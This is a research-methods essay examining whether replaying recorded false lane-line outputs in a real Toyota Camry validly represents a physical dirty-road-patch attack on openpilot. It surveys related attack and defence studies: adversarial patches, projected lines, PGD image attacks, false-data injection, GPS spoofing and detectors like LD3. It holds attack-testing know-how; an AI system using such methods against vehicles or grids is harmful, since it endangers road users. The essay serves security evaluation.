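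The word "activated" is less clear when applied to the brakes. If the Lexus was travelling at 28 mph and the dummy at 5 mph, the gap was closing at about 10 metres a second, so a warning 1.5 seconds before impact would have come when they were about 15 metres apart. Hard braking at 8 metres per second squared would have slowed the car to the dummy's speed after the gap had shrunk by about seven metres. So if the car was at its set speed, the system probably warned first and then braked late, gently or not at all. Zhou and colleagues give no braking force or impact speed that would settle this.

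The paper also doesn't report a run in which the Lexus's own system had to stop for the dummy without openpilot's involvement. Openpilot recognized the picture of a car through its camera, but that doesn't show how the dummy appeared on the Lexus's radar. The warnings suggest that the system detected something, though perhaps less reliably than it would detect a real car.

### Cardboard boxes as a braking target

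The same problem affects the finding that automatic emergency braking (AEB) never activated in the Camry's ten collisions. AEB can fail to brake because it missed a hazard it was designed to recognize, or because it wasn't designed to recognize that kind of object.

Toyota's precautions describe the pre-collision system as "not designed to detect animals, road cones or pylons, road debris, or other objects". They list vehicles and pedestrians as the main things it detects, with bicycles, motorcycles and guardrails added in some later versions, and a cardboard box fits none of these categories. Mazda's *Advanced Smart City Brake Support (Advanced SCBS) (Some Models)* describes a similarly limited system, which brakes for vehicles and pedestrians but not for walls.

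Cardboard is also a poor target for radar. Dry cardboard lets most radio waves through, so an empty box returns a weak signal. Metal reflects most of them, so anything metal inside would make the box easier to detect.

The forward collision warning sounded in half the runs, so the system did respond to something. Openpilot can also issue such warnings on some cars, but it had detected no vehicle ahead, so the warnings almost certainly came from Toyota's system. Toyota says that roadside objects such as guardrails, trees and walls can trigger its system even when a collision is unlikely. A warning therefore doesn't show that the system had identified a box as something to brake for.

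The swerve made detection even harder. Toyota cautions that its system may miss objects that are not directly in front of the car or that appear suddenly. The boxes were outside the lane, so they were not directly in front of the car until openpilot steered toward them. According to Toyota's *TSS-C and TSS-P*, the system may also cancel automatic braking if it interprets a turn of the steering wheel as the driver taking evasive action. Openpilot's steering might have had that effect, but Sato and colleagues report no data showing that it did.

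Official braking tests use targets that resemble real road users to the test vehicle's sensors. UN Regulation No. 152, which Zhou and colleagues followed for their simulated braking, requires either an ordinary passenger car or a soft target with the features that the sensors use to identify one. The ISO 19206 standards specify such soft targets. A typical soft car is made of foam panels, so a test vehicle can hit it without serious damage, and has a printed covering and materials that give it a car's radar signature.

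Sato and colleagues say their boxes resemble the set-ups in vehicle crash tests. They cite, among other sources, a page called "Collision Avoidance Strikeable Targets for AEB", about targets made for testing automatic emergency braking. A cardboard box is soft like these targets, but may not look the same to a camera or radar.

The 60% failure rate that Sato and colleagues cite matches one from a test with purpose-made targets. AAA's *Pedestrian Detection Research Fact Sheet* (2019) describes tests of four cars, including a 2019 Camry, with simulated pedestrians. ITS International reports that the cars hit an adult crossing in front of them 60% of the time in daylight at 20 mph. The rate rose to 80% for two adults standing beside the road, and every car hit an adult immediately after a right turn. These averages across four cars don't show how often a Camry should brake for a box, but they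 do show that braking often fails even for recognized targets, especially those not straight ahead.

Two extra sets of runs would have made the result much easier to interpret. In one, the Camry would drive straight at the boxes with AEB on and no injected trace. If it still didn't brake, the lack of AEB braking in the attacked runs would be little evidence about the attack. In the other, the trace would steer the Camry toward a soft target car. If AEB braked for that target on a straight approach but not during the swerve, the swerve probably prevented the braking.

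The boxes stood in for a roadside barrier or an oncoming vehicle, which Toyota's system might also have missed. Toyota warns that the system may not recognize a vehicle approaching head-on, and mentions guardrail detection only for Toyota Safety Sense 3.0, a later version. So AEB might well have failed to prevent the crashes that Sato and colleagues had in mind. But the Camry runs are weak evidence for this, and they provide almost no evidence about how the system would respond to a stopped car in the next lane, which it was designed to recognize.

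Later systems may also behave differently. Toyota's manual for a newer model lists walls among the objects the system can detect on cars without a manual transmission, so applying a 2019 result to those cars would require a new test.

### Outputs that an injected trace leaves untouched

Injected outputs can also conflict with live ones inside openpilot. The network produces many outputs from the same image, so a patch that bends the detected lane lines may change others too. By version 0.8.9, it had 6,472 outputs, which Zhou and colleagues say include lane lines, vehicles ahead and the car's own movement. If a tester overwrites some of these and leaves the rest live, the software receives a mixture that no single image would have produced.

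In the dirty-road study, openpilot used confidence values to weight the lane lines against the predicted path. Suppose a tester moves the midline 60 centimetres to the left and leaves the predicted path unchanged. The desired path moves 54 centimetres if the lane lines carry 90% of the weight, and 30 centimetres if they carry 50%. Jiao and colleagues found that confidence in the lane lines drops near a patch, so combining false lines with confidence values from a clean road could exaggerate the attack.

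Zhou and colleagues recorded seven seconds of video behind another vehicle and later played it to a simulated car in place of its live camera feed, to make the car hit the vehicle ahead. In 72.6% of runs, the car instead drifted into the neighbouring lane without a collision, because the recorded lane lines did not match the real ones. This side effect would not have appeared if they had injected only the recorded distances. When the researchers chose a starting point where the recorded and live images almost matched, 95.1% of runs ended in a collision with the vehicle ahead or an object at the roadside.

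For cruise control, it also matters whether the tester overwrites the camera's estimate or the final estimate, which combines camera and radar data. Zhou and colleagues found that radar reduced the error caused by their image attack but did not prevent the collision. Overwriting the combined estimate removes even that partial correction.

The network's memory of earlier frames causes a different error. A real patch affects that memory while it is in view, and the effect could last for a few frames after the car has passed it. In an injected run, the live network receives only images of the clean road, so its memory is unaffected and the car can return to correct lane lines as soon as the trace ends. This probably made little difference if the Camry hit the boxes while the trace was still playing, but it would matter in a test of whether a car can recover after an attack.

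Processing time is easier to preserve. Sato and colleagues replaced the network's outputs at the end of lane detection, which suggests that the network kept running and the false outputs arrived at the normal time. If a tester skipped the network, the outputs could arrive earlier than in ordinary driving. At 28 mph, a car travels about 63 centimetres in one 50-millisecond frame.

An attack that runs on the device can add delay. Zhou and colleagues measured about 10 milliseconds for the object detector that located the vehicle ahead, a fifth of the time available for each frame. Replaying the resulting distances would not reproduce this delay. That doesn't matter for the dirty-road attack, because a printed patch adds no computing load.

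### What the driver can see

There was no patch on the road, so the first sign of the attack that the Camry's driver could see was the car's movement, or possibly the bent lane lines on openpilot's screen.

An earlier sign would matter because the swerve leaves the driver little time to respond. In Sato and colleagues' survey, the attack began to take effect about one second before the car left its lane. A driver who needs 2.5 seconds to respond would have to start reacting 1.5 seconds before the swerve began, or about 19 metres earlier at 28 mph. Only something visible on the road could prompt a driver that early, and an injected attack puts nothing there to see.

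The 2.5-second figure comes from a California handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and at least 0.75 seconds to act. The figure is meant for braking, but Sato and colleagues argue that it also suits a driver who has stopped actively steering. It may be optimistic, because in a simulator study they cite, 40% of drivers failed to prevent a crash that came 6.2 seconds after Tesla's Autopilot stopped working.

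Whether seeing the patch would help the driver depends on how suspicious it looks. Even one second before the attack would succeed, fewer than 25% of participants in Sato and colleagues' survey said they would take over driving when shown the most conspicuous dirty pattern. At 2.5 seconds before, about as many said they would take over for the two subtler patterns as for a plain patch with no attack pattern. For this attack, leaving out the driver's view of the patch may therefore not change the result much.

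A driver who notices a more conspicuous attack could change the result completely. Zhou and colleagues seated 30 people in a parked car and showed them an image of a large patch other researchers had designed for the back of a truck. This time, 80% said they would take over. Both studies asked people about pictures, so neither measured how quickly a driver would act on a real road. But a tester who injected only the false distances from the truck patch would leave out the sight of the patch, which most of these participants said would make them intervene.

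Zhou and colleagues' simulations show how strongly such an assumption can affect a result. Their simulated driver normally ignored image changes averaging less than 15%, and the image attack succeeded in 82.6% of runs when emergency braking shared the attacked camera or was off. When they made the driver sensitive to changes of 1%, the success rate fell to 20.4%, and at 0.5% every attack failed. A more alert driver could notice the altered images, even if the false distances and the car stayed the same.

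Chen and colleagues varied the driver's reaction time instead. With a driver as the only safeguard, a one-second reaction prevented 77.5% of accidents from the steering attack, compared with 48.3% at 2.5 seconds and 40% at 3.5. These figures may overstate how many accidents a driver would prevent. The simulated driver responded to lane departure warnings and to the detected distance from the lane lines, but the attack injected only a false curvature and left the detected lines correct. A patch that bends the detected lines can also prevent the warning, as the injected lines did in the Camry.

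Warnings and automatic braking can also interfere with a driver who reacts correctly. When the simulated attack affected both distance and steering, the driver alone prevented 69.2% of accidents, but the driver, command limits and independent AEB together prevented only 51.7%. Chen and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to AEB overriding the driver. But the driver and command limits prevented even fewer accidents without AEB, 38.3%, which suggests another cause as well. The limits may have interfered with the driver's response, but the study doesn't isolate how.

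## How common output injection is in cyber-physical security research

In their February 2021 workshop paper, Sato and colleagues give a third reason for injecting a trace into the Camry, besides the scale-model evidence and the wish not to block a road. They call trace injection "a common practice" among researchers who evaluate physical attacks on cyber-physical systems, but cite no examples.

The full study omits this sentence from the matching paragraph, which gives the other two reasons in almost the same words. The sentence is also missing from the account on Sato and colleagues' project website and from the slides for their conference talk. They may have left it out only to save space. But the claim is worth checking, because a reader who doubts the method could take it as reassurance that other researchers have already dealt with its problems.

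Researchers often overwrite signals, but the claim is about evaluating physical attacks, and many of the apparent precedents come from work done for other purposes.

### When the false signal is the attack

Power-grid research provides a clear example. A grid operator estimates the state of the network, x, from a list of meter readings, z. In the simplest model, z = Hx plus noise, where the matrix H describes how the readings depend on the state. The operator's software calculates an estimate x̂ and looks for bad data by checking the size of z − Hx̂, the part of the readings that the estimate can't explain. In 2009, Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed that an attacker who knows H can choose any error c and add Hc to the readings. The estimate then shifts by c, but the unexplained part stays the same:

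(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

Researchers call this *false-data injection* and often study it by changing numbers in a simulated power grid. This reproduces the attack directly, because a real attacker also only changes numbers.

Researchers do the same with real machinery in industrial testbeds. SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a small working treatment plant in Singapore. To make a widely used dataset, researchers ran it for eleven days and altered sensor readings and commands on its network during the last four. If a controller receives a false low reading from a tank, it keeps filling the tank, and the real water level rises. The researchers assume the attacker has access to the plant's network, so they are again doing what the attacker would do.

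The 2022 study by Zhou and colleagues belongs in this group. They overwrote openpilot's gas, brake and steering commands in a simulator. They chose these commands because they thought researchers had studied them less than sensors and neural networks, and because existing safety checks might miss false commands that stayed within normal limits.

The simulated car approached another vehicle at 60 mph, and its simulated driver took 2.5 seconds to react to a warning or a visible anomaly. Zhou and colleagues counted it as a hazard when the car followed too closely, stopped for no reason or left its lane. They compared several ways of choosing when to attack, for how long and with what values.

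| How the attack was set | Runs | Runs with a hazard | Runs with an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and duration, fixed values | 14,400 | 39.8% | 22.9% |
| Random start, 2.5 seconds, fixed values | 1,440 | 53.5% | 35.8% |
| Start chosen to suit the traffic, random duration, fixed values | 1,440 | 26.9% | 23.1% |
| Start and duration chosen, fixed values | 1,440 | 76.6% | 55.0% |
| Start, duration and values all chosen | 1,440 | 83.4% | 44.5% |

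All five rows come from the same injection point in the same software, yet the hazard rate varies threefold. Which of the last two attacks is worse depends on the measure. The attack in the last row used smaller values, so the simulated driver almost never intervened, but it also caused fewer collisions. The road also affected the results. With the smaller values, steering right caused a hazard in every run, while steering left caused one in only 37.5% of runs. Zhou and colleagues attribute a similar difference with the larger values to the car starting nearer the right guardrail on a left-hand curve.

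An attacker with software in the car can pick the timing and values that work best, while one using a road patch is limited to the outputs the patch produces. The study is a good precedent for overwriting signals in openpilot, but it also shows how much the result depends on exactly what the tester injects.

In its simulation, the car crossed a lane line 0.46 times a second even without an attack, although Zhou and colleagues recorded no hazards in those runs. They blame poor coordination between openpilot's steering and speed control. Such frequent crossings would be alarming on a real road, so the link between openpilot and the simulator may also have contributed.

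Some researchers use real control equipment for this kind of test. *Systematic assessment of cyber-physical security of lane keeping control system* (Wang, Huang and Yang, 2023) studied cyber-attacks on a commercial lane-keeping system from the Chinese carmaker Dongfeng. It used *hardware-in-the-loop* experiments, which connect real control hardware to a simulated vehicle, and judged the attacks by their effect on lane tracking, comfort and stability. The study again concerns cyber-attacks, so it is not a precedent for replacing a physical attack with a recording.

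### False readings as a test of a defence

Drone research contains many more examples of injection. Detectors such as SAVIOR and PID-Piper compare what a drone or ground rover is doing with what a model of its normal behaviour predicts. A convenient way to test such a detector is to add code to the vehicle's software that alters a sensor reading during a run. This avoids broadcasting false satellite signals outdoors, which is illegal in many countries and could mislead nearby receivers.

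A test of whether a detector notices false readings can use signals that no particular attack has produced, because a detector that misses a plausible false reading has a weakness even if nobody has built a device to cause it. But a test meant to show that a particular patch causes crashes has to use the perception outputs that patch produces.

The choice of signal can determine how effective a defence appears. In *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested LD3, a defence for self-driving cars that estimate their position from satellite signals, LiDAR and motion sensors. Earlier research had found that false satellite signals could shift this estimate sideways, making the car steer out of its lane. LD3 compares the estimate with the car's place in the lane according to openpilot's lane detector.

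Shen and colleagues used 562 attack traces based on recordings of ordinary drives. The cars in those recordings had stayed in their lanes, so the camera images didn't show the effect of an attack. The researchers assumed that an error in the estimated position would move the car equally far in the opposite direction, and added that movement to the lane detector's normal output. This resembles the offset method for repairing a replay, except that the offset represents the car's drift, and they assumed the lane detector worked normally.

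LD3 adds up the disagreement between the two sources over time:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + |rᵢ| − b)

Here rᵢ is the difference between the two sideways positions at step i, and b is an allowance for normal error. LD3 raises an alarm when S passes a threshold. It detected every attack, on average before the car had drifted half a metre, and raised no false alarms.

The method of constructing the traces guaranteed some disagreement between the two sources, so the test mainly measured whether LD3 could distinguish an attack from normal error. This was feasible because the sources always agreed to within 0.6 metres in normal driving, while the attacks aimed for deviations of 1.3 metres on local roads and 1.9 metres on highways.

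The formula also shows how an unrealistic signal could make a detector look better than it is. If b is 0.5 metres, a constant disagreement of 1.3 metres adds 0.8 to S at each step and one of 5 metres adds 4.5, so the larger error triggers the alarm more than five times as fast. A constant disagreement of 0.4 metres never triggers it.

SAVIOR's results on the same traces suggest that this matters in practice. Shen and colleagues report that SAVIOR is highly effective on small vehicles when the attacker aims for deviations of 5 to 10 metres, but that it did only slightly better than random guessing on their car traces. They suspect that a model of a car's motion isn't accurate enough to expose deviations of one or two metres. If they had injected ten-metre jumps, they might have concluded that SAVIOR protects cars well.

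A good defence test therefore needs small, slow errors as well as obvious ones. It should also include attacks designed to get around the defence. According to the 2022 *SoK*, only three of the eight papers it found with effective new defences for autonomous driving had tried such attacks.

The Camry test was partly a test of defences, because it examined whether features such as emergency braking could prevent the crash. Work on drone detectors is a reasonable precedent for that if the swerve resembles one an attack could cause. It is a much weaker precedent for attributing the ten collisions to a dirty road patch.

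### Physical attacks reduced to a model

Research on sensor attacks offers the closest match to the workshop paper's claim. The 2022 *SoK* gives four examples of a trend in which researchers model what an attack can do to a sensor's data, then use the model to run many digital tests.

| Physical attack | How researchers represented it digitally |
|---|---|
| Light beams aimed at a camera | Lens flare added to images |
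| Sound that disturbs a camera's stabilizer | Blur added to images |
| Laser pulses aimed at a LiDAR | A limited number of false points added to its data |
| False satellite signals | A false position chosen by the attacker |

The *SoK* says researchers had either validated these models in physical experiments or based them on earlier literature. So the workshop paper's claim is reasonable if "trace injection" includes any digital substitute for a physical attack.

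But the first three examples replace sensor data, and the perception software still has to process that data. A lens flare has no effect on the car unless it causes a detection error. In the Camry, Sato and colleagues replaced the perception software's output, so the attack could not fail at that stage.

The models also limit the attacker to different degrees. The LiDAR model restricts the number of false points, whereas the satellite model lets the attacker choose any position. In the Camry trace, the simulator and the patch drawn in it limit the attacker. Sato and colleagues had physical measurements of the steering that a printed patch produced in single frames, but not of the whole sequence they injected.

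### How few studies tested a whole vehicle

The *SoK* covers 53 papers on attacks and defences for the AI in autonomous vehicles, mostly published between 2017 and 2021. Papers that deal with several parts of the driving system count more than once, which gives 63 entries. Of these, 57 tested the attacked or defended part by itself, and only 16, or 25.4%, tested the effect on the whole driving system. For camera object detection, the most studied part, the share that tested the whole system was 7.4%.

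The survey doesn't count trace injection separately, but its figures limit how common injection into real cars could have been. Its comparison of methods lists eight papers that tested whole systems in simulation, including the dirty-road study, and three that used real vehicles. Four of the six people who wrote the workshop paper, including Sato and Shen, also worked on the survey, so they were involved in the survey that classified their own study as simulation.

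The Camry test doesn't fit either category well. It used a real vehicle, but what the camera saw had no effect on the steering while the trace was playing. According to the survey, researchers who use real vehicles typically also deploy the attack physically. In one of its three examples, Jing and colleagues also attacked lane detection through markings on the road surface, and the driving system steered a real car during their test. Staging a physical attack on lane detection was therefore difficult, but possible for at least one research team.

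Only three of the 53 papers used a real vehicle, so at most three could have used trace injection. Overwriting perception outputs in a moving car was therefore rare in autonomous driving research of that period.

However, the workshop paper's claim covers all cyber-physical systems, and the *SoK* compares driving with two other fields. All the drone attack studies in an earlier survey tested the whole system, as did 94% of attack studies on speech and speaker recognition. These figures don't necessarily support the claim, because a whole-system test isn't necessarily an injection test, and the attacks in these fields are often of a different kind.

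| | Autonomous driving | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that use software, networks or other digital access | 11.1% | 53.8% |
| Share of research devoted to defences | 14.3% | 49% |

More than half of the drone attacks were digital, so many researchers could carry out the real attack by changing data. Nearly half of the drone research concerned defences, for which a range of plausible false readings may be enough. Neither kind of study has to show that a physical object produces a particular sequence of perception outputs. This is often the hardest part to show in driving research, where most attacks change the scene or the signals reaching a sensor.

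### Injection since 2022

Researchers have since injected perception errors more openly, often to study what would happen if perception failed in a given way. In 2025, for example, Nascimento and colleagues studied which errors cause collisions, and Chen and colleagues studied which safety features help. Both studies make output injection look more established than it was in 2021, but both ran in simulation.

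Small vehicles make it easier to run injected and physical attacks on the same hardware. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) compares five types of attack on low-cost robots that follow a track at one to two metres a second. A neural network predicts a target point from images of the road, and the robot steers toward it. Each version of an attack was tested in ten runs, each with five seconds of normal driving and then eight seconds under attack. The main measurements come from a wheeled robot, the Yahboom X3.

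In one attack, the researchers overwrote the target point after the network had predicted it. In another, they used a projector to shine false lane lines onto the track, which the camera captured as part of the scene. A third, projected gradient descent (PGD), altered the camera images through repeated calculations on the robot's own computer.

| Attack | Average steering deviation | Change in processing time | Change in frame rate |
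|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting the network's output | 0.72 | 2.1% longer | 0.3% |
| Altering images with PGD | 0.42 | 3,360% longer | 68.5% lower |
| Projecting false lane lines | 0.27 | 6.5% shorter | 4.0% |

The deviations are on the robot's own steering scale, measured from its average steering in runs without an attack. Ordinary turns could therefore count as deviations, but attacks that only delayed or dropped frames produced deviations below 0.1, so ordinary steering probably explains little of the difference.

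Overwriting the output changed the steering 2.7 times as much as the projected lines did. This shows how much their effects on steering can differ on the same robot when nobody has matched the injected values to the physical attack. It doesn't estimate how much injection exaggerates a physical attack, because the researchers chose the false target points independently of the projector. They also assumed the attacker already had access to the robot's software, so overwriting the output was an attack in its own right in their study.

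The PGD attack ran on the vehicle's own computer and required so much computation that the frame rate fell by more than two-thirds. Replaying a recording of the network's false outputs at the normal rate would reproduce the wrong target points but not the slower control.

The projector experiment also weakens one of the usual reasons for injection, because staging a physical attack on a slow robot costs little and endangers almost no one. Unlike the stationary scale model, a small robot can show whether a physical attack produces false outputs in a moving vehicle, though not whether a Camry's emergency braking would work.

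### What common use can justify

Common use can show that a method is practical and that other researchers accept it for some purpose. It can also make results easier to compare if researchers inject at the same point and report the same measurements. A new study can reasonably rely on earlier work of the same kind if it overwrites commands to represent malicious software or alters sensor readings to test a detector.

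The relevant precedents for the Camry would be studies that replaced a physical attack with recorded perception outputs. Sato and colleagues name no such studies, and injection is most commonly used for other purposes in grids, plants and drones. The digital models of sensor attacks are closer precedents, but each model's credibility depends on the measurements behind it, and those measurements provide no evidence about a road patch.

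Popularity can also be a poor guide to whether a method works. The *SoK* found that 90.5% of entries tested a single part of the driving system, and 74.6% did nothing else to measure the effect on driving. It criticizes researchers for relying on component testing, by far the most common practice in the field, because an attack can fool a detector almost every time and still not change how the car drives.

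The workshop paper would have made a stronger case by citing even one study in which researchers injected lane lines into a car, repeated the test with the physical attack, and found that the car moved the same way both times.

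## Evidence from software fault injection and vehicle-in-the-loop testing

Software dependability researchers have put bugs inside a program, injected wrong values at its interfaces in separate runs, and checked whether the system failed in the same way. This kind of comparison is missing for the Camry. Vehicle engineers drive real cars on empty tracks while a computer simulates the traffic. Both groups have had to ask when an injected signal is a fair substitute for its cause, though neither was studying road patches.

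### Faults, errors and interfaces

In software dependability, a *fault* is a defect in a component, such as a missing line of code. An *error* is the incorrect state that the fault causes, such as a wrong value in memory. A *failure* occurs when the error makes the program crash or produce a wrong result. An error that passes from a component to the program using it is an *interface error*. In the dirty-road study, the patch corresponds to the fault, the bent lane lines to the interface error, and the collision to the failure.

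Most large programs contain components that other people wrote, and those components may have undiscovered bugs. To learn how such bugs would affect the whole system, testers add bugs on purpose, for example by deleting a condition or a function call from a component's code. Lanzaro, Natella and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Study of Injected versus Actual Interface Errors*, describe two problems with this method. Testers often don't have a commercial component's source code, and changing its compiled form accurately is very difficult. Many of the added bugs also have no visible effect, so running them wastes time.

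Injecting errors at the interface avoids both problems. The tester doesn't change the component but overwrites the values that pass between it and the rest of the program, so every run contains an error. Sato and colleagues had the same two advantages, since they didn't need a patch on the road and the Camry received false lane lines in every attacked run.

### Whether the two methods are equivalent

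In *Injection Of Faults At Component Interfaces And Inside The Component Code*, Moraes, Barbosa and colleagues (2006) tested whether faults injected at a component's interface have the same effect as faults inside its code. They ran two sets of experiments on realistic Java and C applications. In one, they corrupted the parameters passing through a component's interface. In the other, they changed the component's code to imitate typical programming mistakes, chosen using an earlier study of bugs in released software. The two methods affected the system differently.

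Natella, Winter and colleagues (2018) report in *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces* that this study and an earlier one by Jarboui and colleagues both found that the mix of failures, such as crashes and wrong results, depended on where errors were injected. Working on Linux, Jarboui and colleagues found that errors injected at system calls, where ordinary programs ask the operating system to do something, did not represent faults in device drivers, which lie much deeper in the system. The farther the injection point is from the fault, the more processing lies between them that could have changed the error.

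Moraes and colleagues accept that this mismatch may not matter when the aim is to find weaknesses in a component. A program that crashes on an invalid value has a weakness wherever the value came from. The mismatch matters when a tester uses injected errors to estimate how real bugs would affect a system. The Camry test could likewise be used to find weaknesses or to estimate the effect of a real patch, and only the estimate requires the injected lane lines to match those the patch would produce.

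### What a faulty component passes on

A difference in failures shows that the injected errors were a poor substitute but doesn't show what was wrong with them, so Lanzaro and colleagues compared the errors themselves. They added 2,957 faults, one at a time, to three widely used software libraries. For each fault, they ran a program that uses the library and recorded every value the library wrote to memory that the program could reach. They compared this record with one from the unmodified library.

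| Library | Purpose | Faults added | Faults with no visible effect | Wrong return values accompanied by other corrupted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libxml2 | Reading and writing XML files | 1,471 | 68.0% | 55% |
| Libbzip2 | Compressing data | 463 | 72.4% | 100% |
| SQLite | Storing data in a database | 1,023 | 47.9% | 100% |

Of the faults, 61.8% had no visible effect. The other 1,131 made the program crash, hang or give a wrong result, or corrupted shared data without affecting the result. Among the faults that corrupted shared data, 50% to 60% affected much more than eight bytes, and the median for each library was between 50 and 110 bytes. These errors are quite unlike the single-bit or single-byte flips that many injection tools produce.

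Other tools change only a function's return value, the result it passes directly to its caller. In these experiments, 75.2% of wrong return values came with corrupted data elsewhere. For example, a faulty function that reads from a disk may read the wrong data and also return the wrong number of bytes read. Injecting only the wrong number would pair it with correct data, a combination that never occurred in the experiments on SQLite or Libbzip2.

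Lanzaro and colleagues used only the first library call in which the two records differed. After that call, the main program had started reacting to wrong data, so later differences might have come from its reaction instead of the fault. The same problem arises once a car has swerved off its normal path, because its perception outputs then reflect both the patch and the car's new position.

Natella and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, extended the work to ten programs from a standard benchmark and 10,287 faults. The programs performed tasks such as finding routes, compressing video and processing XML. Interface errors occurred in 31.8% of all experiments, or 55.6% of those in which the fault had a visible effect.

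Among the experiments that produced corrupted data at an interface, an error signal (such as an error code or a forced stop) or both, 45.8% had only corrupted data, 38.2% had only a signal and 16.0% had both. A test that injects only error codes would therefore miss the most common case, which is corrupted data without any warning.

Of the corrupted numbers, characters and pointers, 83.0% fitted a pattern the researchers had defined in advance. The most common pattern was an offset from the correct value, while flipped bits were uncommon. In most programs, new errors appeared in only one or a few calls to the faulty component. The main exceptions were three programs that called the component in a loop, where errors could appear in hundreds of calls.

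Natella and colleagues conclude that the usual error models do not accurately emulate software faults. They recommend injecting silent errors as well as signalled ones, corrupting larger parts of a data structure together, and using offsets from the correct value alongside the traditional bit-flips and extreme values. They also recommend repeating the injection across many calls when a program calls a component in a loop.

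The "actual" errors in both studies came from bugs that the researchers had added, though they based the types of bug on fixes to real software and cite earlier research in which such changes produced realistic errors. Neither study showed that richer injection makes a system fail as a real bug would, and Natella and colleagues leave that validation as an open problem. The two studies are therefore better evidence against simple injected errors than for any particular replacement.

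### What carries over to perception outputs

Most of these criticisms concern errors that a tester picks from a list without simulating any cause. Sato and colleagues recorded their trace while openpilot drove over a simulated patch, so its values at least came from one run with one cause. The criticisms apply more strongly to Chen and colleagues' steering test, which changed only the target curvature, although a real patch would also bend the detected lane lines.

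The finding about return values is a reason not to replace only part of the perception output, since all of it comes from one camera image. Sato and colleagues probably avoided this problem inside openpilot by replacing all the model's outputs.

Confidence scores also partly serve as an error signal. Jiao and colleagues found that the network's confidence in the lane lines falls near a patch, although the network doesn't report that the patch has fooled it. A trace with false lines and normal confidence would omit this partial signal of a real attack, which could make a confidence-based defence look useless.

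More than 60% of the 2,957 faults that Lanzaro and colleagues tried had no visible effect. If a tester had injected an interface error in place of each fault, every run would have contained an error, and the tester could not have learned how often the faults had no effect. Similarly, ten collisions in ten injected runs don't show how often a patch would bend the lane lines, which can only be measured in a test that includes the patch.

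The percentages describe errors in C and C++ programs, where a wrong value is often a special number such as 0 or a number offset from the correct one. They do not apply to openpilot's lane lines, which are long series of positions. The advice to concentrate errors in one or a few calls would also be misleading, because an error in a single frame barely moves the car. Steering is more like the programs that call a component in a loop.

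Software researchers can also control their comparisons far better than vehicle testers can. Lanzaro and colleagues checked that two runs without a fault produced identical records, so they could attribute any difference to the fault. Drives along the same road always differ, so a tester comparing a recorded trace with a physical attack first has to know how much the outputs vary between ordinary runs.

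Software fault injection and attack research also define a representative test differently. Software researchers want errors typical of the bugs that escape normal testing, so it matters how common each kind of bug is. An attacker can choose the most effective patch, however unusual, so an attack test is representative if it injects outputs that a real object could make the camera and network produce.

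### Real cars in virtual traffic

A closed test track is safe partly because it is empty, so engineers can't use it to see how an automated car behaves in traffic. In *vehicle-in-the-loop* testing, a physical vehicle interacts with a partly or fully virtual environment. Engineers can stimulate its sensors with artificial signals, add virtual objects to the sensor data, or send the driving software an object list, which directly gives the positions and speeds of nearby road users. An object list enters the processing chain at about the same point as the Camry's lane lines.

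Henry Liu and Yiheng Feng at the University of Michigan developed a well-known example at Mcity, the university's test track in Ann Arbor. Liu and Feng (2019), in *Development of an Augmented Reality Environment for Connected and Automated Vehicle Testing*, report on a project that began in January 2017. The system works in a loop:

1. A traffic simulator contains a virtual copy of the track, with virtual vehicles driving on it.
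2. The real car's movements on the track are the input for a matching virtual car in the simulator.
3. The simulator calculates how the virtual traffic moves around that car.
4. A wireless link sends information about the virtual traffic back to the real car, whose software responds to it.

The traffic signals on the track and in the simulator also stay synchronized. *An Augmented Reality Environment for Connected and Automated Vehicle Testing and Evaluation* cites the empty roads at closed test facilities as the reason for building the system. In the University of Michigan's *Combining real, virtual worlds improves driverless vehicle testing*, Liu says that engineers can build a library of scenarios and practise them without risking damage or injury. According to The Autopian, Mcity has since opened the track to remote researchers, who can load their own software into a car there and test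 it among real and virtual road users.

| | Trace injection in the Camry | Virtual traffic at Mcity |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle and road | Real | Real |
| What the software receives | Recorded false lane lines | Live information about virtual traffic |
| Effect of the car's movement on the signal | None | The simulator updates the traffic around the car |
| What the car can hit | Cardboard boxes | Only virtual vehicles, in the simulator |
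| What the car's own sensors detect | A road without a patch | A track without the virtual vehicles |

Mcity's method avoids the main weakness of a fixed recording, which is that the recording doesn't respond to what the car does. If the real car brakes late, its virtual copy does too, and the next message describes the new situation.

Both tests share the weakness shown in the last row of the table. A carmaker's emergency braking system that relies on its own camera and radar can't detect a vehicle that exists only in a wireless message. If Sato and colleagues had replaced the boxes with a virtual truck, the car wouldn't have had to hit anything, but Toyota's braking system would have had nothing to detect. To test it, they would have had to stimulate its sensors too or use a physical target.

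A simulator also has the exact positions of its virtual vehicles, so unless the tester adds realistic errors, the driving software receives more accurate information than its sensors could provide. Mcity's set-up is well suited to testing what a car does with information about traffic, but not to testing whether it would perceive that traffic correctly.

Liu, Xiang and colleagues argue in *An Augmented Reality-Based Proving Ground Vehicle-in-the-Loop Test Platform* that safety tests run entirely in simulation are unreliable because they lack precise models of sensors and traffic. Using a real car removes the need to model its brakes, tires and steering, but the behavior of the virtual drivers around it still has to be modelled realistically.

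### How often researchers check against reality

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) surveyed 235 peer-reviewed studies published since 2018 on the differences between simulated and real driving tests. Of these, 179 tried to reduce the differences, most commonly by combining simulation with real equipment or people (56 studies). Those 56 include 28 studies with a vehicle in the loop on a road or track and 21 that mixed real and virtual surroundings, though some studies may be in both groups. Injecting virtual content into a real car is therefore an established method in safety testing, although the survey doesn't count how many studies injected perception outputs.

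Checking is also common. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 132 studies compared simulated and real results directly or under matched conditions. But such a comparison supports only the quantities it covers. The survey sorts the most relevant measurements into four groups:

| What researchers measured | Studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception | 107 |
| The driving system's behaviour or path | 96 |
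| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration and steering | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Only 61 studies used measurements from at least two of these groups, and only three used all four. This is a serious gap in the case for trace injection, which relies on a link from perception through steering to a collision. A study can show that simulated images closely resemble real ones without showing that a car would steer the same way in response to both. Even studies that used several kinds of measurement may not have connected them, and Lambertenghi and colleagues say they can't tell from their data how many did.

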